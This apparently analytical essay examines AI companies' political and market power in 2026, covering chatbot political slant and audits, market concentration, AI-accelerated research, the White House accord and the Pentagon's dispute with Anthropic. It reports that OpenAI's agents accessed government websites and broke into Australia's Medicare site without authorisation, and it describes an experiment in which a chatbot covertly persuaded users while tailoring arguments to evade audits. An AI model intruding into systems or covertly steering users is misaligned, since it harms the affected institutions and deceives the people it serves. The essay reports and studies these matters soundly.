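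Some evidence supports the order's premise that models lean left. SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis of model responses on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view. These figures depend on which issues the newspaper picked, and they do not show whether anyone chose the slant.

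Technology companies objected that the rules were too vague to follow. In October 2026, the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the disputed wording and calls for "reasonable efforts" at factual answers (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The same month, the Pentagon issued its own guidance and told its buyers that compliance with the order was mandatory (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

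The American rules are far milder than China's because they apply only to government purchases and do not require approval before a public release. But officials still decide what counts as ideology, and the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as examples. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its model cautious on those subjects, and if it sells the same model to the public, those users will get the same cautious answers.

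### What an audit can detect

Auditors can show that a model is slanted much more easily than they can show why. A developer's region influences the training text, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that outsiders have trouble separating these influences. Some models write out intermediate reasoning, which can help. Chang and colleagues report that before rating Xi, DeepSeek wrote that it must acknowledge his role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". This reads like an instruction, although a model could also learn such caution from its training text.

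Whether a slant is intentional matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. A company can withdraw a bad prompt in minutes but cannot easily remove three million copied articles. The distinction between intentional and accidental slant also blurs over time, because a company that learns of an accidental slant and leaves it in place is choosing to keep it.

Velez and colleagues argue that auditors could catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. A calculation supports them. If a chatbot slips in its message in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random conversations contain at least one example is:

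1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The experimental chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who sampled 100 conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one example. The auditor would still have to distinguish it from the occasional mentions of basic income that ordinary chatbots make. The experimental chatbot also argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. These arguments would partly cancel out across all users, so an auditor looking for an average slant might find very little. Catching this kind of steering requires test accounts with different political views, like those in the abortion audit.

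### Do users notice, and do they leave?

People notice open persuasion far more than stealth persuasion. Velez and colleagues found that an overt conversation raised people's ratings of how hard the chatbot was trying to persuade them by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The overt conversation was also far more persuasive, so a company that wanted a larger effect would probably have to arouse more suspicion.

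People who become suspicious of a chatbot do not necessarily stop using it. The stealth chatbot's users kept using it, and they trusted it about as much as other users trusted the ordinary version. But the researchers paid them to take part, so the experiment is a weak test of whether real customers would leave.

### What if one assistant did most of a person's reading?

In *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026) argue that AI companies have a new kind of power. Social networks sort what other people write, while chatbots write the text themselves. A newspaper owner who wants to slant the news needs editors and reporters to cooperate, and they can refuse or leak the plan, whereas a chatbot's owner needs only someone who can edit the prompt. A few models answer questions for more than a billion people, and critics fear that this creates a single point of control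 over what the public reads.

Common replies to this concern are that users can switch to another chatbot, rival models give different answers, people expose blatant steering, and subtle steering has had little effect. These are good replies today, at least in countries with a free market in chatbots, but some would no longer hold if one assistant chose and summarised most of what a person read.

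The finding that subtle steering has little effect would be the least reliable, because it depends heavily on how rarely the subject came up. Even now, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year in which the chatbot could slant its answers on these topics without raising them itself. An assistant that delivered all of a person's news would have many more such opportunities, and it could also leave stories out, which the experiment did not test.

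Switching to another chatbot still need not be difficult. Velez and colleagues asked participants to bring a summary of their preferences from their old chatbot to the new one. But people switch because something bothers them, and a user with nothing to compare the assistant against might never notice what was missing.

Disagreement between rival models would still help journalists and auditors, who can put the same question to several of them. Comparing models helps less when they share a slant, such as the one from state media in their training text, or when one government regulates them all. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023 and applies its rules to every public chatbot developed there, so competition and the ability to switch chatbots already give its citizens little protection.

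Exposure would probably survive best, because it takes only a few alert people to expose a company. However, Grok's South African episode was unusually easy to catch because Grok posted absurd answers publicly on X. Private answers that were only slanted would take longer to expose. Users would then have to hear about it, and if they got their news through the assistant, the company at fault would control how much of the story they saw.

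## Is the supply of language models concentrating in a few companies?

Rival chatbots protect the public from a slanted one only if independent companies run them. For now, several companies do, and they have competed fiercely. But they depend on chips and data centres that far fewer companies supply, and the competition could end if one developer's AI speeds up its research much more than its competitors' AI speeds up theirs.

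### Why size lowers costs

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, while serving those people costs extra for each one. If F is the fixed cost of developing the model, Q the number of users and c the yearly running cost per user, then:

average cost per user = F / Q + c

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and $20 a year to run for each user. To cover its costs in a year, the developer needs $50 from each user if it has 100 million users, but only $23 if it has a billion. A newcomer with an equally good model and 100 million users would have more than twice the average cost of a company with a billion.

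The advantage of size shrinks as companies grow. Going from one billion users to four billion would save only another $2.25 per user, so four companies of a billion users each could share a market of four billion at little extra cost. Economies of scale like these lead to a few suppliers, not necessarily one. But the number of companies that can survive falls as the development cost, F, rises. If F were $30 billion, the company with a billion users would need $50 from each user, and the one with 100 million would need $320.

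Spending is rising very fast. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Only part of that is a fixed cost as the formula defines it, because a company with more users also needs more computers to serve them.

Data centres also favour rich companies because the owner has to pay for them in advance. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers can rent capacity instead, but then they depend on the owner. Chips and electricity are also scarce, and chip factories and power stations take years to build, so even a newcomer with plenty of money may have to wait.

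Popular products also generate data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies that run their own models could train them directly on users' feedback, which developers who give their models away would find hard to match. A company with more users would get more feedback, which would help it improve its model and attract still more users. This is plausible, but it has not yet kept competitors far behind.

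### From chips to chatbots

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examines competition at each stage of production. Its market shares for chips and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) are for 2023, and both markets have changed a lot since. The table adds Epoch AI's figures and the companies' user counts.

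| Stage | Signs of concentration | Signs of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023 | Shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled, measured by computing power, between the second and third quarters of 2026 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies had 74% of the market in 2023 | SpaceX, which is not one of the large cloud companies, owns the largest AI data centre |
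| Models | Only 8 developers offer the best quality available at some price | There were 2 such developers three years earlier |
| Chatbots | ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 | Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 |

Nvidia's 90% share excludes Google's chips, which are not graphics processors. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped chips equivalent to two million of Nvidia's H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia therefore has a serious competitor, but that competitor is also one of the world's largest companies. China has struggled to build a comparable alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's in Tennessee.

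There is much more competition in models. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 active models, up from 22. Most of these trail the leaders. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index on 1 September 2026 were all closed, meaning that only their developers could run them or let others use them. The next four were all open-weight.

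The developers are also less independent than they appear. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, pointed out in *Artificial Power* (2025) that Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google both backed Anthropic, so Google owned part of a direct competitor to Gemini. A cloud company can profit from any successful chatbot whose developer rents its computers.

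### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. For four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, it is:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Ten companies with 10% each give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. Squaring makes the large companies count for more. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same figure, so the market with four unequal companies, whose index is 3,000, is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal ones. If its two smallest companies merged, the index would rise to 3,400.

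America's 2023 merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, is above 1,800. The markets for graphics processors and cloud computing both exceeded that level. Nvidia's 90% share of graphics processors in 2023 alone contributed 90², or 8,100. The three largest cloud companies together held 74%, which contributes at least 74² / 3, or about 1,825, the figure if their shares were equal.

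We can't do this calculation for language models, because market shares are difficult to obtain, according to the OECD. User counts are a poor substitute, since many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini and would be counted twice. Revenue is better for judging whether a company could raise its prices. To judge influence over opinion, we would want to know how much of what people read comes from each chatbot, including Google's AI summaries.

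The index also doesn't measure whether the same company stays on top. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). If two companies with those growth rates started with 70% and 30% of a market's revenue, they would have about 45% and 55% a year later. The index would fall only from 5,800 to about 5,050, even though the smaller company had overtaken the larger one. The few suppliers in such a market would still be under pressure to compete.

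### How fast are prices falling?

The best evidence against a few companies controlling the market for language models is that prices are falling. Customers usually pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Three recent estimates all show token prices falling after adjusting for quality, but at very different rates.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
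| OECD, January 2024 to April 2026 | A price index adjusted for the models' quality | About 51% |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The cheapest way to reach a given test score | About 92% |
| Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | Advertised prices for a given level of ability | About 40% |

The OECD reports that prices fell by nearly 80% over 27 months, or about half each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall each year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less.

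In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 advertised prices with a scale of ability estimated from models' test scores. Zhu estimated that the price of a given level of ability fell by 40% a year, with a wide margin of error, from about 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from new models that were more capable at a similar price. A given model's price hardly changed after release, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026, though the margin of error for so short a period is large.

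Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate holds constant. Epoch AI's estimate applies to someone who was satisfied with the best model of early 2025 and has kept switching to the cheapest equivalent. That person has saved far more than someone who always buys the newest model, though the newest model has improved. Even Epoch AI's rate of price decline slows as a given level of performance ages, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later.

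The price per token is also different from the price of a completed task. AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, partly because the available data cover few models and rely on a single measurement of each model's token use. But a person who asks a chatbot about the news needs only a short answer, and the price of that has fallen.

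### Cheap products from few sellers

A steep fall in prices doesn't prove that a market has many suppliers. Even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall. Suppose demand for a monopolist's product declines steadily as the price rises and reaches zero at $100. The most profitable price is then halfway between $100 and the cost of serving one more customer:

price = (100 + cost) / 2

If that cost falls from $60 to $6, the monopolist's most profitable price falls from $80 to $53, even without competition. If a 1% price rise instead always lost the same percentage of customers, the price would fall by 90%, just as the cost did. So the price alone doesn't show how much competition there is.

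Two or three companies can also compete hard if customers can switch easily. A company that has spent $38 billion on a data centre gains from selling its capacity at any price above the running cost, because an idle data centre earns nothing. Investors may also be subsidising customers. The AI Now Institute cites reports that OpenAI lost $5 billion in a year and Anthropic $5.6 billion. Those figures are old, but losses like these mean that a low price can be temporary, since a company might raise it once weaker competitors have run out of money.

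Turnover among the leading developers is stronger evidence of competition than falling prices. The OECD found that developers offering the best combination of price and quality usually kept their lead for only a few months. Epoch AI's data also provide evidence of competition, since prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach that level can charge a premium only briefly before others catch up, though they acknowledge that technical improvements could produce a similar pattern.

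Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that falling prices could help the leading companies keep their customers. These companies' own models are rapidly getting cheaper at any given level of ability, so customers who want last year's performance at a low price don't have to switch to a smaller competitor.

### A three-month lead

Open-weight models limit the power of the leading companies, because a customer who dislikes a closed model can run an open-weight one instead. The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the less protection they give. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the day a closed model on public sale first matched the latest open-weight models' scores on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was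 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Such a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. An average over time is therefore more informative, and Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

The lag may be longer for some purposes. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests probably show better how a model handles something new.

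Leading companies have had little time to exploit an advance before a cheaper alternative arrived. When Moonshot launched Kimi in October, it charged half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Kimi scored 55 on one index, behind Opus at 58 but ahead of the best models then available from OpenAI and Google. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Answering questions about politics doesn't require the world's best model, so no company can monopolise that ability by being a few months ahead.

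Open weights do much less to reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing. A start-up can download Kimi for free, but to serve 100 million people it would have to rent many computers, quite possibly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It would also have to persuade people to use its product instead of the assistant already on their phone or the summary at the top of their search results. The OECD lists default settings, exclusive deals and bundling with existing products among the main risks to competition in AI applications.

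The supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed either, because it depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models and on governments allowing them to. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Comparisons of public models can't show how far ahead a company is in private. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models. If the leading developer used a new model internally for six months before releasing it, an open-weight model three months behind the best public model would be nine months behind the developer's best private one.

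This would matter most if the private model helped to build its successor. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a competitor that progresses at the same rate. If the leader then doubles its pace for a year while the competitor's stays the same, the leader makes two years of progress in one, and its lead grows to 15 months. If both double their pace, the competitor needs only six weeks instead of three months to reach the leader's current position. So AI-accelerated research creates a lasting lead only if one company gets much more out of it than the others.

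The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal performance data, spending on compute and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

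The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. AI can also practise most easily on tasks with clear right answers, so progress may be slower in messier work. But METR found no obvious obstacle to the acceleration continuing over the next year.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the assessment's reasoning. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knows things about doing research with AI that its competitors don't, which is one of the conditions for a lasting lead. This is weak evidence,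 though, because companies usually keep their methods secret whether or not they are valuable.

A company can also reach an important level of acceleration before the public hears about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

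In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building better AI was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

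The two statements could both be true. AI could contribute a great deal to a laboratory's progress without making that progress faster than before, for instance if each advance had become harder to find. Things may also have changed in the few weeks between the statements. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it relied on measurements. But it was still a company's account of itself, and Google had no equivalent of METR's visit.

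If Anthropic has doubled its pace and Google hasn't, a gap between them should open within a year or so. The leaders' public models show little sign yet of pulling away. Kimi was about three months behind in December, no more than the average lag for open-weight models over the year. A company could hide its lead by holding back its best models, but it would lose the revenue from selling them, a large sacrifice when compute bills are $10 billion a quarter.

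Selling the best model only to chosen customers can make the public safer from hackers, but it can also make a market less open. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models to a select group of companies because of what the models could do in cyberattacks. The OECD accepts that this was the reason but warns that such arrangements can give the chosen companies an undue advantage.

A financial crash could also reduce the number of competitors. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the AI boom was a bubble. If investors stopped funding losses, companies with other profitable businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, could carry on, while specialised developers might have to sell to a larger company. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Few other companies could keep spending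 on that scale without outside money.

### What competition authorities have done

American courts have found that Google, one of the main suppliers of language models, held illegal monopolies in search and in parts of online advertising. In September 2025, the judge in the search case barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The ban was meant partly to stop Google from using its power in search to win the chatbot market too.

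Authorities have been more cautious about the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and warned that the terms could make switching providers harder. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. That March, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

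The OECD advises authorities to monitor AI markets, make it easier for customers to switch products, and examine acquisitions and partnerships that could shut competitors out. It acknowledges that acting early may discourage useful investment, while acting late may leave a dominant company too well established to challenge. With several developers still overtaking one another, there is a good case for protecting smaller companies' access to chips, cloud services and customers, but a much weaker one for breaking up the developers.

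These measures would do little about a lead that came from faster research. American competition law forbids companies from excluding their rivals unfairly, but it allows a company to become dominant by making a better product. A developer whose AI made it unbeatable could therefore legally take the whole market.

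## How much political influence do AI companies have today?

AI companies have easy access to American leaders and have so far avoided binding federal safety rules, but they have also lost many political fights. Most Republicans that AI political committees supported in 2026 lost, and the Pentagon tried to cut one leading developer off from much of its business because it refused a demand.

### Money in the midterms

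A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz back Leading the Future, the main super PAC opposing strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for regulation.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts midterm spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs at $250 million. Cryptocurrency accounted for $170 million of that, leaving about $80 million for AI. The AI spending is less than 3% of the almost $3 billion that all political advertisers had spent by early August. It is also less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a day, so AI companies could easily afford far more in future elections.

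Super PACs like to advertise the share of their candidates who won, but this is a poor measure of influence. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive:

(74 + 10) / (74 + 18) ≈ 91%

Its success rate was only 56% in the competitive races, where money might have made a difference. AI and cryptocurrency groups both spent in many safe seats, so a high overall success rate would be weak evidence that either group's spending changed the results.

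These groups' combined results in close races were poor. Of the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by 4 November, the side they supported had lost nine, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Picking sides by coin toss would do at least that badly about 7% of the time. The AI groups also lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it is an opponent and had good reason to describe them that way.

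These losses do not prove that the money had no effect. Spending can also influence politicians who are not its targets. Leading the Future reportedly spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. The governor had signed the law by December 2025, so defeating Bores in a 2026 primary could not have stopped it. But the campaign could discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills. White argues that cryptocurrency groups get much of their leverage in Congress from politicians' fear of being targeted, which election results do not measure.

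### Access and information

Campaign money does not explain all of the companies' access. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dined alone with President Trump on 27 September. The next day Amodei brought suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader. Seven months earlier, Trump had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Amodei had not regained favour by backing the president's party. He probably had access because Anthropic makes something the government wants and knows things about it that officials don't.

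Governments often depend on AI companies to tell them what has gone wrong. OpenAI confirmed in September that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier without the company noticing. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

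OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report such incidents. If governments leave these rules to the companies, governments will have trouble regulating failures that the companies decide not to count. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the intrusions into the American websites, and governments could avoid depending on the companies by employing people with the same skills.

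### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with Trump. Brockman signed for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four parts:

1. Each company sets up internal controls on its models.
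2. It assigns a team to prevent them from intruding into other people's systems.
3. It hires an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. It creates a committee of its own board to review the auditors' reports.

No public authority receives the reports or can penalise a company that breaks the agreement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He had not named these people or defined their powers. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

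Trump praised the accord as "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. A more modest defence is that outside audits are better than none and that the signatories accepted that turning the steps into law later might make sense. Görgen objects that the president has made self-regulation official policy just after the companies failed to contain their own systems.

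Görgen's criticism seems right about enforcement. Publicly listed companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but regulators inspect those auditors, and executives can go to prison for false accounts. The AI accord includes similar audits but no such penalties. Amodei himself said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

The accord is weaker evidence that the companies control the president. He had already sided against strict regulation, so he might have preferred a voluntary agreement even if nobody had lobbied him. The signatories also wanted different things. Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development and was promoting a bill the day before the accord, which gave him less regulation than he had asked for. But all of them benefited from Trump's support for building data centres quickly despite local objections, as reported in The Straits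 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

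In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. On surveillance, he objected that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and the court record in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Clearinghouse) establish what happened next.

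| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
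| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in California rules the government's actions unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

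The two courts ruled differently partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. The law before Judge Lin defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim based largely on the company's criticism in the press. The day after the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

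A majority of the appeals court, which was reviewing the designation under the other law, held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. Anthropic argues that this decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Its request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from military contracts, but Lin's ruling bars the government from enforcing the wider ban covering federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

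### Who had power over whom?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a calmer version of this argument, that a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses of its technology. The concern is reasonable because a company that could stop a military operation would have a power nobody elected it to use, and voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president.

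Anthropic did not have that power. Its restrictions were terms in a contract, and it could not see what the military asked Claude, change a model already in use or switch it off. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the transition. Hegseth told him that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's refusal would have been much closer to a veto if no other company had had a good enough model.

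The ban also indicated how much the government depended on Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The Pentagon allowed 180 days, which suggests that replacing Claude in military systems was harder. In April, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. The government could quickly give up an ordinary chatbot, but it still wanted a model with abilities it couldn't easily get elsewhere, even from a company it had called a threat to national security.

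The opposite fear is that a government can force companies to do what it wants. The Pentagon had little hold over Anthropic as a customer, because their $200 million agreement was worth about 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because it would have made other companies choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for the contractor ban.

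The government could not make Anthropic give in, but it could make refusal very expensive, and it got what it wanted from competitors. The dispute therefore supports the fear of government pressure more than the fear of corporate defiance. Other companies have watched Anthropic spend most of a year in court, and some may prefer to agree quietly next time.

A future demand could concern what a chatbot tells the public about politics. Lin's decision offers some protection, since it treats punishing a company for its public criticism as unconstitutional. But a company would need the money and courage to sue, and the public might never hear about a demand the company accepted.

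### Is concentration already a political fact?

Many critics think this focus on elections and lawsuits misses most of the companies' power. *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Employers use it to manage workers and governments use it in immigration enforcement, often on people who cannot opt out or challenge a mistake. The report also argues that companies use the race with China and promises of superhuman AI to discourage regulation, and that government contracts help support businesses that lose money.

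The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) that AI magnifies the power of those who use it, and that a few companies should not control a technology that democracies will rely on. They therefore favour publicly developed models as an alternative to corporate ones.

These arguments identify a real kind of power. A company that decides how a widely used model behaves makes choices for millions of people without asking them, and a benefits office that relies on the model may be unable to explain its own decisions. But Weber defined power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance, and the companies have been much less successful where people have resisted. Brennan and colleagues themselves call the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption".

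In 2025, after lobbying by technology groups, Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Xinhua reports that in December Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws that the administration considered more than "minimally burdensome", and told officials to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. This gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed a new one, the RAISE Act, the same month.

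Public opposition has also limited the companies' political influence. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats win important races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had already begun changing their tactics in response to hostility from voters in both parties. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually local permission, so its neighbours have bargaining power that a chatbot's users lack.

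The companies often work against one another too. Brockman funds opponents of regulation, while Anthropic funds its supporters. When OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". But rivalry does not always divide them. Several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. They could all expect to suffer if the government could blacklist any supplier that argued with it.

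The industry's opponents still have the harder task. To regulate AI nationally, they need a bill that passes both houses of Congress and that the president signs, or enough votes to override a veto. Companies that are content with voluntary rules need to block the bill at only one of those stages. They can therefore lose most of the races they spend money on and still keep the federal law they prefer, at least until the public cares enough about AI to make blocking a bill politically risky.

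## Would citizens keep their bargaining power if AI did most of the work?

Citizens would still have their votes and property, but they would lose the leverage that comes from their work being needed. Nobody knows whether votes and property would be enough to protect their bargaining power, because no modern state has managed without most of its people's work. By late 2026, AI had probably made it harder for some young people to find jobs, but it had not replaced anything close to most work.

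### The argument from being needed

The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers and owners need ordinary people to work, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers and officials.
2. This need gives people leverage, because they can withhold what they provide.
3. AI could do the work, generate the taxable income and staff the state, so rulers and owners would no longer need people.
4. People would then lose their leverage, and nothing else would protect them as well.

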